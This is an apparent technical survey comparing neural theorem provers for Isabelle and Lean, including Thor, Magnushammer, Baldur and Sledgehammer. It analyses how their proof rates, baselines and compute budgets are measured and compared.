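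Because the kernel checks the rebuilt proof, a mistake by an external prover can only waste time. This mattered in practice because the first version of the translation was unsound, and Sledgehammer regularly suggested "proofs" that failed in Isabelle. Rebuilding can also fail when the external proof is correct. According to the Sledgehammer manual included with Isabelle (2025), E and Vampire now search in higher-order logic, but Metis is limited to first-order logic, so it may not find their proofs again.

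### Why induction is difficult

The lemma about sums, `fun_sum_commute`, shows where this approach usually fails. Its short proof depends on the rule `infinite_finite_induct`, which applies to any property of sets, so a prover has to choose the property. Here the right one is "moving $f$ inside the sum over this set leaves the value unchanged".

First-order formulas can quantify over objects but not over properties of objects, so an induction rule has no direct translation into first-order logic. *Definitional Quantifiers Realise Semantic Reasoning for Proof by Induction* (2020) argues that the translation loses the essence of an inductive problem. Higher-order provers can express the rule, but they have to find the right property among infinitely many. *HybridProver* (2025) still describes induction as a weakness of Sledgehammer and suggests that language models might help.

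Often the only missing step is the first one, applying the induction rule. Once someone has applied it, the remaining goals are ordinary ones that Sledgehammer can work on without choosing a property.

### How Thor learns when to call the hammer

In Thor, a language model can write that first step and leave the choice of premises to Sledgehammer. Jiang and colleagues had found that their model chose premises poorly. Only 1.9% of the steps it wrote with premises advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of the steps it wrote without any.

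Each of Thor's training examples pairs a proof state with the original proof's next step. A program tries Sledgehammer on each state. If Sledgehammer succeeds, the program replaces the original step with a special token that stands for a call to Sledgehammer. Otherwise, it leaves the example unchanged.

In a proof that $\sqrt2$ is irrational, for example, one step must show that $a$ is even, given that $2b^2=a^2$. The original step uses the tactic `smt` with the premises `even_power` and `oddE`. After a hammer token replaces this step, the model no longer has to predict those two names, only that a hammer call works in this state. During a test, whenever the model writes the token, the search program calls Sledgehammer on the current goal.

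Jiang and colleagues also trained a version on the original steps and called Sledgehammer whenever the model wrote `metis`, `meson` or `smt`. They attribute uses of these tactics in human proofs to Sledgehammer. This version proved 55.4% of the PISA theorems instead of 57.0%. They conclude that learning which premises to use distracts the model. That may be right, but the 1.6-point difference on 3,000 theorems could also be chance.

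### Thor's search limits

Like other step-level searches, Thor extends the most probable partial proof first. It keeps at most 32 proof states in its queue, and the search ends when one of the following happens:

- Thor finds a proof.
- The queue is empty.
- Thor has queried the model 300 times.
- 500 seconds have passed.

An ordinary step may run for 10 seconds. Sledgehammer has a separate default limit of 30 seconds and uses five external provers.

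The 500 seconds can run out long before the 300 queries. A search has time for only 50 steps if each uses its full 10 seconds, and for only 16 Sledgehammer calls if they run one after another and each fails after 30 seconds. Thor's proof rate therefore depends partly on the speed of the machine, unlike a proof rate measured with a budget that limits only the number of samples. Most searches probably end before the 500 seconds are up, since Jiang and colleagues needed about 50 hours on Google's TPU processors for 1,000 theorems, or three minutes per theorem if they counted hours on the whole machine.

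Other systems use Sledgehammer more sparingly. The search program in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) calls it only after its own tree search has failed, because calling it at every step would take too much computation. The program then ranks all the proof states it reached and passes the top few to Sledgehammer.

### What Thor's lead shows

Jiang and colleagues compared Thor with its two components on the same PISA theorems. The language model in the second row has the same design and search limits as Thor's but cannot call Sledgehammer.

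| Method | Proof rate | Limits per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% | 120 seconds |
| Language model with search | 39.0% | 300 queries, 500 seconds |
| Union of the two | 48.8% | Both of the above |
| Thor | 57.0% | 300 queries, 500 seconds |

Counting every theorem that either the language model or Sledgehammer proved gives a proof rate 9.8 percentage points higher than the language model's alone. Thor's rate is 8.2 points higher than this combined rate, a difference of 246 theorems.

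Jiang and colleagues interpret the 8.2 points as the share of theorems that Thor proved by using both components together. However, the subtraction gives only a net difference. Let $t$ be the share of theorems that only Thor proved, and $u$ the share that the language model or Sledgehammer proved but Thor missed. Then

$$t-u=57.0-48.8=8.2,$$

so $t$ is at least 8.2 points, and larger if Thor missed anything that its components had proved. It probably did miss some, since Sledgehammer has 30 seconds per call inside Thor and had 120 seconds when it ran alone.

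Chance, on the other hand, may make the hammer's contribution look larger than it is. The model samples its steps at random, so Thor may have proved some of these theorems without calling the hammer, because it drew better steps than the plain language model did. Running the plain model a second time would show roughly how many theorems luck can add.

Even so, cooperation between the components is the most likely reason for most of the lead. Thor had less time than the union, which could use up to 620 seconds per theorem. The proofs also fit this explanation, because Thor found about as many proofs with at most one premise as the plain model did, but several times as many that needed two or more.

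One theorem that only Thor proved comes from a development about weight-balanced trees, a data structure for storing ordered items. It says that deleting the largest item from a non-empty tree reduces the tree's size by one. Thor's proof has five steps:

1. The model starts an induction on the tree, using the rule `del_max.induct`.
2. It calls `simp` to simplify.
3. It simplifies again with `clarsimp`, this time also taking pairs apart.
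4. It calls the hammer, and Sledgehammer returns an `smt` step with two premises, `size_rotateR` and `size_wbt.simps(1)`.
5. A last `simp` finishes the proof.

Neither component had managed the whole proof alone.

The benefit was smaller on miniF2F, where Thor proved 29.9% of the test problems and the union proved 27.5%, a difference of about six problems. Competition problems probably depend less on finding the right lemma in a large library.

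### A stronger baseline for Sledgehammer

Mikuła and colleagues followed Jiang and colleagues' setup for Sledgehammer, with the same five external provers and a slightly newer version of Isabelle, but gave each run 30 seconds instead of 120. Sledgehammer still proved 38.3% of their PISA theorems, because they ran it under several settings and counted a theorem if any run proved it. They do not report the number of runs or how the settings differed.

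The size of Thor's lead depends on how much effort goes into running the Sledgehammer baseline. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the language model missed about 38% of the theorems that Sledgehammer proved. If the same were true of the stronger baseline, Sledgehammer would add about 14.6 points to the language model instead of 9.8. The union would reach 53.6%, and Thor's lead would shrink from 8.2 points to 3.4. This is a rough estimate, because the two papers tested different numbers of theorems, and Thor might also improve if its hammer calls used several settings.

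Similarly, on miniF2F, Sledgehammer alone proves 10.4% of the test problems, and adding the heuristics from *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* raises this to 20.9%. Mikuła and colleagues sensibly used the higher figure in their headline comparison.

### Magnushammer and its budget

Mikuła and colleagues needed the baseline for Magnushammer, which replaces Sledgehammer's relevance filter with a neural network. A PISA theorem typically has 30,000 to 50,000 available premises. The network converts the proof state and each premise into lists of numbers and selects the 1,024 premises whose lists are most similar to the state's. It then reranks the selected premises by processing each one together with the state.

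Magnushammer runs Isabelle's tactics directly with premises from this ranking, instead of passing them to external provers as Sledgehammer would. It tries only the top premise first, then the top two, the top four and so on up to 1,024. One of these tactics, `smt`, does call the external solver Z3.

Mikuła and colleagues define the budget per theorem as

$$C=(\text{number of tactics})\times(\text{number of list sizes})\times(\text{time limit per attempt}).$$

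In the main experiment this was $36\times14\times2$ seconds, or about 1,000. For Sledgehammer they used

$$C=(\text{number of processor cores})\times(\text{time limit}),$$

and assumed 10 cores. A 30-second run then costs 300, so three or four such runs would cost about as much as Magnushammer.

The Magnushammer paper acknowledges that Sledgehammer's budget is hard to estimate because of its complex internal architecture. Isabelle had access to 32 cores in the experiments. If Sledgehammer kept all of them busy, its budget was more than three times the paper's estimate, and if it used only five, one for each prover, its budget was half the estimate. The paper argues that Magnushammer's lead would hold even under the unrealistic assumption that Sledgehammer used a single core.

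The time limit is also soft, according to Isabelle's 2025 manual, and excludes the time for preparing the problem. By default, Sledgehammer divides its search into 24 time slices for each core it detects, which gives 192 on an eight-core laptop and 768 on a 32-core machine. Two researchers who both report "Sledgehammer, 30 seconds" may therefore have used very different amounts of computation.

Both formulas also leave out some computation. Magnushammer's omits the neural network's computation and all preparation for training, including 150,000 processor hours of running Sledgehammer to generate extra training examples. But it counts the full two seconds for every attempt, although many tactics finish much sooner.

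### Magnushammer's results

Magnushammer proved 59.5% of the PISA theorems in a single step, 21 points more than Sledgehammer and slightly more than Thor did with its multi-step search. Since the two hammers' budgets are hard to compare, a better test of the neural network keeps the tactics and the budget of 1,000 and changes only how the premises are ranked. Ranking them with BM25, a standard word-matching method, proves 30.6%, and ranking them with a general-purpose text model from OpenAI proves 36.1%. The trained network therefore adds more than 20 points at an equal budget. Some of that gain may come from PISA's split, because the network can learn in training which premises the neighbouring proofs use.

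Thor's proof rate rose from 57.0% to 71.0% when Mikuła and colleagues replaced Sledgehammer with Magnushammer, even though they used a language model with 86 million parameters instead of 700 million. They kept Thor's queue of 32 and its limits of 300 queries and 500 seconds, and gave each Magnushammer call a budget of 200, enough for 100 two-second attempts. If a call did not finish the proof, the program could add up to two of the resulting proof states to the queue.

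Better premises may not explain the whole 14-point gain, because the new version of Thor could also try the hammer in many more places. Mikuła and colleagues measured the 500 seconds as if all attempts within one Magnushammer call ran in parallel, so a failed call counts as about two seconds. That leaves time for 250 failed calls in a search, compared with 16 failed Sledgehammer calls at 30 seconds each.

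Mikuła and colleagues combined the results of all their single-step methods, including Sledgehammer, and got a proof rate of 65.5%. At least that share of their PISA theorems can be proved with one tactic and the right premises, so a method that is very good at selecting premises can score well on PISA without planning longer proofs.

*IsaMini* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has since reported 69.1% on PISA with one attempt per theorem and 79.2% with eight. Its language model writes the outline of a proof in a simplified proof language, and an improved version of Sledgehammer fills in the steps. One attempt can therefore include many Sledgehammer calls, each with its own search.

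### Sledgehammer without external provers

In 2025, Sledgehammer gained a mode that resembles Magnushammer, described in *Sledgehammering Without ATPs*. The mode passes up to 64 premises from the ordinary relevance filter straight to 13 of Isabelle's tactics, none of which depends on an external tool. This can help with goals that are easy for Isabelle's automation but hard for the external provers. For example, in a formalisation of a theorem by Askold Khovanskii, the ordinary Sledgehammer ran out of time trying to prove that adding lists element by element is associative, but the new mode found a proof.

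The paper reports the following success rates on 5,000 goals from Isabelle's library and the Archive of Formal Proofs:

| Method | Goals proved |
|---|---|
| Tactics without premises | 28.5% |
| Tactics with 0 to 64 premises | 46.8% |
| External provers, 30 seconds | 72.1% |
| External provers and tactics without premises | 74.1% |
| External provers and tactics with 0 to 64 premises | 74.6% |

Trying every tactic with each of eight premise counts, at two seconds per attempt, could take 208 seconds. A selection of 32 combinations takes at most 64 seconds and proves 46.7% of goals, almost as many as the full set. The new mode adds 2.5 percentage points to the external provers' result, but running the tactics without premises is enough to add 2.0.

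Sledgehammer does much worse without external provers, yet Magnushammer beats it with a similar design, probably because Magnushammer selects better premises. Tactics can handle far fewer premises than external provers, so they need a ranking that puts the right ones near the top. This agrees with the results for BM25, which proved only about half as many theorems as Magnushammer with the same tactics and budget.

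The 72.1% is a success rate on goals that include intermediate steps from inside proofs, which are often much easier than whole theorems. It does not mean that Sledgehammer would now prove that share of PISA. Tactics without premises prove 28.5% of these goals but only about 10% of the PISA theorems in Mikuła and colleagues' experiments. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) reports an older success rate of 48% from a test by Böhme and Nipkow, who gave three provers two minutes each on 1,240 goals from various Isabelle files. For the same reason, that figure is not a PISA baseline either.

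The two published Sledgehammer baselines on PISA come from versions of Isabelle released in 2021. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026* (Makarius, 2026) lists further improvements to Sledgehammer as late as October 2026. The current version may well prove more than 38.3% of the PISA theorems, but finding out would require running it on PISA, because we can't infer its proof rate there from its results on other goals.

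## The comparison of Baldur with Sledgehammer and Thor

First and Ringer compared Baldur with three results from the Thor paper: 25.7% for Sledgehammer, 39.0% for a language model with step-level search, and 57.0% for Thor itself. They drew three conclusions. Whole-proof generation proves at least as many theorems as step-level search with a smaller model, it needs about a sixth of the accelerator time, and it proves many theorems that Thor misses. (Accelerators are the specialised processors that run the language model, here Google's TPUs.)

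### Whole proofs against step-level search

The 39.0% belongs to a model that searches without a hammer. It differs from Baldur in much more than the way it writes proofs:

| | Baldur, statement only | Baldur, with file text | Language model with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof rate | 40.7% | 47.5% (8B), 47.9% (62B) | 39.0% |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 8 or 62 billion | 700 million |
| Input | Theorem statement | Statement and preceding file text | Current proof state and previous step |
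| Limit per theorem | 64 proofs | 64 proofs | 300 queries, 500 seconds |
| Test theorems | 6,336 | 6,336 | 3,000 |

The difference in test theorems matters least, because the 3,000 theorems are a random sample from the same test set. Given only the theorem statement, Baldur leads by 1.7 percentage points, which is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. With 16 samples instead of 64, it proves 34.8% and falls behind. The two methods therefore seem to do about equally well when Baldur has 64 samples. First and Ringer's stronger claim, that large language models outperform search with small ones, depends on the versions of Baldur that read the file text.

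Those versions of Baldur can copy from neighbouring proofs, whereas the searching model received only the proof state and the previous step. Even the previous step was useful, since Thor's proof rate fell from 57.0% to 53.6% when Jiang and colleagues removed it. A searching model with access to the preceding proofs might have gained as much from them as Baldur did. But the searching model also has an advantage, because it receives the exact goals at every step and Baldur never does.

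Baldur's smaller model has more than eleven times as many parameters as the model used for search, and it starts from a different pretrained model, Minerva. A little evidence suggests that a larger model would not have improved the search as much. LISA, an earlier step-level prover with 163 million parameters, proved 33.2% of the PISA theorems. Jiang and colleagues reached 39.0% by enlarging the model, adding the previous step to the input and raising the sampling temperature. In their tests on Thor, the previous step added 3.4 percentage points and the higher temperature 1.3. If those two changes added as much without a hammer, making the model four times larger added only about one point. This rough estimate is consistent with the small gain from Baldur's 62-billion-parameter model.

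First and Ringer would reply that model size is part of the method. A search calls its model hundreds of times per theorem, which they say would take too much compute with a large model, whereas whole-proof generation reads the input once and then samples many proofs from it. If so, it is reasonable to compare a large model that writes whole proofs with a small one that searches, provided that the large one uses no more compute.

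Baldur's lead over Sledgehammer is larger, but its size depends on which Sledgehammer result is used. Baldur's best result is 22 percentage points above the older figure of 25.7%, but fewer than 10 above the 38.3% that Mikuła and colleagues later got from Sledgehammer. With three samples and no file text, Baldur proves 25.4% of the theorems, nearly matching the older figure. It would need between 16 and 64 samples to match the newer one. Sledgehammer also needs no accelerator.

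### The sixfold saving

First and Ringer measure cost by how long each method reserves a TPU machine with eight cores. For the search, they use a statement in the Thor paper that 1,000 problems take about 60 TPU hours:

$$\frac{60\times 3600\ \text{seconds}}{1000}=216\ \text{seconds per theorem}.$$

Baldur takes about 35 seconds to sample 64 proofs, and $216/35\approx 6.2$.

Jiang and colleagues report 50 TPU hours for Thor itself, which comes to 180 seconds per theorem and would make the saving fivefold. Both figures may be right. The model without a hammer probably takes longer because it fails more often, and a failed search usually runs until it reaches one of its limits.

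The calculation also assumes that a TPU hour means an hour on the whole machine. If Jiang and colleagues counted each core separately, the search took 27 seconds per theorem and the saving disappears. That reading is unlikely, since 27 seconds leaves very little time for up to 300 queries, each followed by a run of Isabelle.

Reserved TPU time does not include checking proofs, which Isabelle does on ordinary processors. First and Ringer exclude it because ordinary processors are cheap compared with TPUs. They report that the first error in a proof typically comes in the first couple of lines, so most checks are probably short. But if each of the 64 proofs had one step that ran to its 10-second limit, checking them would take more than ten minutes of processor time. Neither paper gives the processor time its method used, so the total computation each method needed is unknown.

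The same measure charges the search for time in which the TPU does nothing, because the machine stays reserved while the model waits for Isabelle to run each step. A rough count of the arithmetic suggests that this waiting, together with inefficient use of the hardware, accounts for most of the difference. PISA's proof states average 369 characters and its proof steps 33. If each query returns one step, a search that uses all 300 queries handles about 130,000 characters, or some 43,000 tokens at three characters per token. Baldur can write up to $64\times256=16{,}384$ tokens. The work per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which gives

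$$43{,}000\times 0.7\ \text{billion}\approx 3\times10^{13}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
16{,}384\times 8\ \text{billion}\approx 1.3\times10^{14}.$$

By this count, Baldur could do about four times as much arithmetic as the search. The actual ratio is probably lower because most proofs are shorter than 256 tokens, but these figures give no evidence of a sixfold saving in computation.

Someone who rents a TPU by the hour and runs the two programs as their developers did still gets this saving. A better search program could reduce it, for instance by working on many theorems at once so that one search uses the TPU while another waits for Isabelle.

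### The union of Baldur and Thor

Baldur and Thor together prove 65.7% of the theorems. First and Ringer used the 8-billion-parameter model with file text for this, which proves 47.5% by itself. The share that both systems prove is then

$$57.0+47.5-65.7=38.8\%,$$

and the remaining shares follow by subtraction:

| | Baldur proves it | Baldur does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor proves it | 38.8% | 18.2% | 57.0% |
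| Thor does not | 8.7% | 34.3% | 43.0% |
| Total | 47.5% | 52.5% | 100% |

First and Ringer say that the union supports their view that the two systems improve on plain language modelling in "largely orthogonal" ways. The results themselves are far from independent. If success with one system made success with the other neither more nor less likely, the union would be

$$1-(1-0.570)(1-0.475)\approx 77.4\%.$$

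Baldur proves 68% of the theorems that Thor proves and 20% of those that Thor misses. This difference is unsurprising, because some theorems are easy for any method.

Their claim, however, is about how each system improves on a plain model. Thor leaves premise selection to Sledgehammer, and Baldur uses a larger model and more context. Suppose both systems prove everything the plain model with search proves, and their additional theorems do not overlap. Thor adds 18.0 points to the plain model's 39.0%, and Baldur adds 8.5. The union would then be 65.5%, and the share proved by both would be 39.0%. The actual figures are 65.7% and 38.8%.

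The match may be a coincidence, because many combinations of successes and failures give the same totals. The theorems that both systems prove need not be the ones that the plain model proves. A better test would combine a large model and a hammer in one system to see whether it gains from both.

Accounts of the 65.7% figure also differ. An announcement from UMass Amherst correctly described "nearly 66%" as the result of combining Baldur with Thor, but the abstract by Xu and colleagues gives 65.7% as Baldur's own proof rate with 64 samples, which is about 18 points too high. Their claim to have beaten Baldur with a single attempt is still correct, and the margin is wider than they state.

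### Results by topic

The overlap calculation assumes that all three rates come from the same theorems. Neither the Baldur paper nor the dissertation by First specifies which theorems the union covers, and Baldur's usual test set is more than twice the size of Thor's. The breakdown by topic in the Archive of Formal Proofs provides a clue:

| Topic | Theorems | Baldur | Thor | Thor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
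| Computer science | 4,019 | 50.0% | 57.5% | 7.5 |
| Logic | 966 | 51.6% | 53.6% | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 2,200 | 41.9% | 50.5% | 8.6 |
| Tools | 102 | 53.9% | 51.8% | −2.1 |

The counts add up to more than 6,336 because a project can have several topics.

Thor's column probably comes from the original 3,000 theorems. Its 51.8% for tools cannot come from 102 theorems, since 52 successes would be 51.0% and 53 would be 52.0%. However, 29 out of 56 is 51.8%, and a random sample of 3,000 theorems would contain about 48 from this topic. If First and Ringer also computed the union on those 3,000 theorems, Baldur's rate there could differ from 47.5% by about a point, and the overlap would shift by the same amount. The 8.7% that only Baldur proves would not change, because it is the union minus Thor's rate.

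First and Ringer conclude that Baldur does better than Thor on tools and about as well on logic. The tools category has so few theorems that the difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so it doesn't show which system is better. They suspect that premise selection explains Thor's lead in mathematics. It may, but Thor's lead in computer science is almost as large, so the table provides little evidence for that explanation.

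### What to compare a union with

Even two runs of the same prover usually prove more together than separately, so the size of a union means little without a control.

An ensemble of ten Baldur models offers a partial comparison for the gain from adding Thor. Adding Thor to a single Baldur model raises the proof rate by 18.2 points, from 47.5% to 65.7%, whereas the ensemble proves 58.0%, a gain of only 10.5 points. Thor evidently proves theorems that additional models like Baldur would not easily prove.

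Testing the main claim, that Baldur proves a further 8.7% of the theorems beyond those Thor proves, would require a second run or a second version of Thor as a control. Jiang and colleagues tested four versions of Thor on PISA, with proof rates from 53.6% to 57.0%, but did not report how many theorems the four proved together. The combined rate could be considerably higher than 57.0%. Thor chooses its steps at random, and Liu and colleagues note that Sledgehammer does not always give the same result under the same conditions.

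A prover can add many theorems to the total of a similar one. TacTok (First et al.), a step-level prover for Coq, extends the earlier ASTactic by also reading the partial proof written so far. It proved 264 theorems that ASTactic did not, increasing the number proved by 20.0%. Baldur adds 8.7 percentage points to Thor's proof rate, a relative increase of only 15.3%. The two increases are not directly comparable, because both Coq provers proved less than 13% of their benchmark, which left more room for improvement. But a relative gain of 15% clearly doesn't require two fundamentally different methods.

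Adding Baldur to Thor takes another 35 seconds on the TPU, about a fifth of the time Thor already uses. A second run of Thor would take about 180 seconds, so Baldur would be the faster addition even if the second run added as many theorems.

### The case for and against the comparison

The comparison is most convincing as a guide for someone with an eight-core TPU and a set of Isabelle theorems who must choose between a small model that searches and a large model that writes whole proofs. Both models were trained on the same part of PISA and tested on theorems from the same test set. The large model proved at least as many theorems in much less TPU time, even without seeing any neighbouring proofs. For this user, it doesn't matter whether the method or the larger model explains the result.

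The comparison is a weak test of the two methods because no two results differ only in whether the model writes a whole proof or a single step. The model's size, pretraining and input also differ, and any of these could explain a lead of a few points. Thor, the best search system, had a proof rate nine percentage points higher than Baldur's best model, using a language model less than a tenth the size of Baldur's smaller one. First and Ringer's conclusion that whole-proof generation is more effective than earlier step-by-step search therefore holds only for search without a hammer.

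The comparison shows that a model can prove a large share of real Isabelle theorems without seeing a proof state or calling a hammer. A table on a later poster by First and colleagues lists only the four proof rates of 39.0%, 47.5%, 57.0% and 65.7%, which makes the comparison look more like a ranking of methods than it is.

### The same model with and without search

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* compares similar methods on theorems from the seL4 verification. Its baselines include FVEL, an earlier system that uses a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write whole proofs. The paper's own system uses a Mistral model of the same size, trained on the same theorems, to write proofs one step at a time.

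| Method on seL4 | Proof rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral, whole proofs | 7.8% |
| Sledgehammer | 40.3% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral, tree search | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral, tree search and Sledgehammer | 77.6% |

Model size cannot explain why search outperforms whole-proof generation here. Whole-proof generation and Sledgehammer also rank in the opposite order from PISA. One likely reason is that seL4's proofs are mostly procedural, so their text contains little information about the goals. The step-level model also trained on 181,887 state-step pairs, while a whole-proof model gets only one example from each of the 26,081 training theorems.

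However, the budgets were probably very unequal. The search tried 7.77 million steps on the 241 validation theorems it failed to prove, or about 32,000 per theorem. The paper does not specify how many whole proofs FVEL could try. It gives all methods a limit of 120 minutes, but reports that only 80.8% of its own system's successful proofs took less than 120 minutes. Counting only those would reduce the 77.6% to about 63%, which is still far ahead of Sledgehammer.

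A smaller experiment in the same paper uses one model throughout, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3.2. On 200 randomly chosen seL4 theorems, it proved 11 (5.5%) without search and 25 (12.5%) with tree search. The paper does not report how many theorems both methods proved, but the difference would be statistically significant even if they had none in common (p = 0.03, exact McNemar test). Retrieving similar steps and relevant premises raised the rate to 33.0%, and adding Sledgehammer raised it to 52.0%.

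This is better evidence for search than anything in the Baldur comparison, because it does not depend on a difference between models. It still doesn't show that search makes better use of a given budget, since tree search with a commercial model cost about $4.10 per theorem, enough to generate many whole proofs.

The advantage over Sledgehammer also varies between projects. The paper reports results for its seL4-trained model on three other developments from the Archive of Formal Proofs. The full system proved 65.1% of the theorems in one about x86 processor instructions, about twice Sledgehammer's 32.6%. It led by only 9.6 percentage points in one about floating-point arithmetic and 7.1 in one about programs that solve logical constraints.

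### Whole proofs with a hammer

Xu and colleagues come closer to repeating Baldur's experiment. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to write whole proofs from the theorem statement and the preceding file text, and tested them on 2,962 PISA theorems. They trained separate versions for Isar and for MiniLang, their simplified proof language, each with and without their improved Sledgehammer. These are the results for the model that started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5:

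| Proof language | Hammer | 1 attempt | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar | No | 40.2% | 50.5% |
| Isar | Yes | 63.9% | 74.3% |
| MiniLang | No | 35.5% | 44.9% |
| MiniLang | Yes | 69.1% | 79.2% |

The version most like Baldur, which uses Isar and no hammer, proves 50.5% in 8 attempts, slightly more than Baldur's best result, which took 64 attempts. Xu and colleagues think the starting model had probably seen the PISA proofs in earlier training. That can't explain much of the result, because Llemma, whose training data excluded proofs with the same names as those in PISA, reaches 48.6% in the same setting. The fine-tuning data was also newer and larger, with about 332,000 proofs.

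Adding the hammer to Isar raises the proof rate by 23.8 points at 8 attempts. This tests whole-proof generation and a hammer combined in a single system, which the union of Baldur and Thor could not do. The result supports First and Ringer's view that the two kinds of improvement can add up. The gain is similar to those in step-level search, where a hammer added 18.0 points for Thor and 17.8 for the fine-tuned Mistral model on seL4.

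MiniLang does worse than Isar without a hammer and better with one, so the value of the hammer depends on the proof language the model writes in. Xu and colleagues' version of Sledgehammer lets the model suggest which premises to use or avoid. It also runs some of Isabelle's own tactics, so not all of the gain comes from the external provers.

Neither of these papers compares whole-proof generation with step-level search using the same fine-tuned model and an equal budget. Such a comparison on PISA would require making a step-level version of one of the 7-billion-parameter models and running both versions without a hammer.

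## Counting the budgets of proof sampling and tree search

Researchers working in Lean have come closer than those working on PISA to comparing whole-proof sampling and step-level search with the same model and budget. But the budget reported with a proof rate may count either complete proofs or single tactics, so their results need to be read with some care.

### The N × S × T notation

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, set out counting rules that are typical of Lean papers. For whole-proof sampling, the budget $K$ is the number of complete proofs. For best-first search, which always extends the most promising partial proof, the budget is

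$$K=N\times S\times T,$$

where $N$ is the number of separate searches, $S$ is the number of tactics the model samples each time the search expands a proof state, and $T$ is the maximum number of expansions in one search. If the model writes only one continuation per expansion, $S$ drops out and the budget is $N\times T$.

The notation for budgets varies between papers. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, write $P\times S\times K$, while Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, write $K\times W\times N$. So $K$ can mean the whole budget, the number of expansions or the number of searches.

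The rules are supposed to make computation comparable across methods, but they only equalize the number of samples drawn from the model. A tactic of a few tokens and a complete proof with pages of reasoning each count as one sample. The convention was still in use in August 2026, when Yuan and colleagues gave InternLM2.5-StepProver a budget of $1\times32\times100$ and an early version of Goedel-Prover a budget of 32. The first budget allows 3,200 tactics and the second allows 32 complete proofs, so InternLM2.5-StepProver's search did not have a hundred times the resources of Goedel-Prover.

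### Converting a search budget into proofs

InternLM2.5-StepProver, a step-level prover with 7 billion parameters, proved 65.9% of the miniF2F test problems with a budget of

$$256\times32\times600=4{,}915{,}200$$

tactic samples per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a later whole-proof model of the same size, proved 82.0% with 8,192 attempts. Going by the number of samples, the search had 600 times the budget.

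If each complete proof has ten tactics, 8,192 proofs contain 81,920 tactics, and the ratio falls to 60. Ten is only a rough assumption. The proofs that BFS-Prover found during training averaged 10.2 tactics in an earlier round and 16.7 in a later one. InternLM2.5-StepProver's proofs averaged 4.44 tactics with its better search method, counting only the shortest proof of each problem. These averages would put the ratio between 36 and 135.

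Counting tokens changes the comparison much more. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B uses about 395 tokens per attempt without reasoning and 3,763 with it. BFS-Prover's model averages about 8 tokens per sampled tactic, according to *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025). In the table, InternLM2.5-StepProver's tactics are assumed to be equally short.

| Maximum per problem | 8,192 proofs without reasoning | 8,192 proofs with reasoning | $256\times32\times600$ search |
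|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the model | 8,192 | 8,192 | 4,915,200 |
| Tactics, at ten per proof | 81,920 | 81,920 | 4,915,200 |
| Tokens written | 3.2 million | 30.8 million | 39.3 million |
| Separate checks by Lean | 8,192 | 8,192 | 4,915,200 |

The search budget is only 1.3 times that of the reasoning model when measured in tokens written. The search also reads a proof state at each of its 153,600 expansions, whereas the whole-proof model reads the same short statement each time. At 300 tokens per state, the proof states would add 46 million tokens of input, although a model can read text much faster than it writes.

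None of this explains why DeepSeek's model scores higher. It is newer and had very different training.

Converting budgets to a different unit can also undermine a claim about efficiency. Xin, Ren and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 54.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 3,200 whole proofs, slightly more than the 54.5% that InternLM2-StepProver, the predecessor of InternLM2.5-StepProver, achieved with $64\times32\times100$. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's budget is 64 times smaller if a whole proof counts the same as a single tactic, but 6.4 times smaller if each proof counts as ten tactics. With 8 tokens per tactic, the search could write 1.6 million tokens, as many as 3,200 proofs of 512 tokens each. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 could write up to 2,048 tokens per proof, including comments that explain its reasoning, so it may not have used fewer tokens.

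The BFS-Prover paper misleadingly lists the budget for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's best result as $32\times16\times400$ in a column of "tactic budgets". This equals the original budget of $32\times6{,}400$, but that budget counted samples, each of which was an attempt to finish the whole proof. At ten tactics per sample, the budget would be about 2 million tactics instead of 204,800, close to BFS-Prover's own $2{,}048\times2\times600\approx2.5$ million. The true number is probably somewhat lower because many of the samples continued a partial proof.

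Converting both budgets to tokens sometimes leaves the ranking unchanged. *FormalMATH* (2025), a Lean benchmark, reports proof rates of 45.88% for BFS-Prover with a search budget of $32\times32\times100$ and 48.94% for the 7-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover with 32 whole proofs. At 8 tokens per tactic, the search could generate about 819,000 tokens. Kimina-Prover would have to average 25,600 tokens per attempt to match that. Even the 72-billion-parameter version averaged fewer on two sets of algebra problems, so whole-proof sampling probably proved more theorems on FormalMATH with fewer tokens.

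### Unused budget and uncounted work

Both kinds of budget are maximums. A search can end early because it finds a proof or has nothing left to try. DSP+, the system in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, splits a theorem into subgoals and searches for a proof of each. By default, it can sample $8\times8\times64=4{,}096$ tactics per subgoal, but it actually sampled about 1,500 per attempt for all the subgoals together. Some subgoals were easy, and some searches reached the 2,400-second time limit. On hard problems, the search often had no states left to expand because it kept at most four different tactics from each set of eight.

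The product leaves out other work entirely. InternLM2.5-StepProver has a second model, called a critic, that estimates how promising each proof state is. Wu and colleagues tested the prover with and without it:

| Search budget | Best-first search only | Half of the searches guided by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| $4\times32\times600$ | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| $64\times32\times600$ | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| $256\times32\times600$ | 59.4% | 65.9% |

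At the largest budget, the critic raises the proof rate by 6.5 percentage points, or 16 problems, but the reported budget does not count the critic's calls. Xin, Xi and colleagues argue that a critic effectively doubles the number of model calls. Doubling looks like an upper limit, since a tactic that fails produces no new state to score. Only half of the 256 searches used the critic, so counting its calls would raise the budget from 4.9 million to at most about 7.4 million.

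BFS-Prover, which needs no critic, reached 70.83% with 2,048 searches per problem. Its highest score, 72.95%, combines the successes from three search settings, and the paper lists the budget for that score only as "accumulative". If each setting had 2,048 searches per problem, the total would be about 7.4 million tactics.

### Choosing a common unit

Every candidate for a common unit leaves something out, and the omission usually helps one side.

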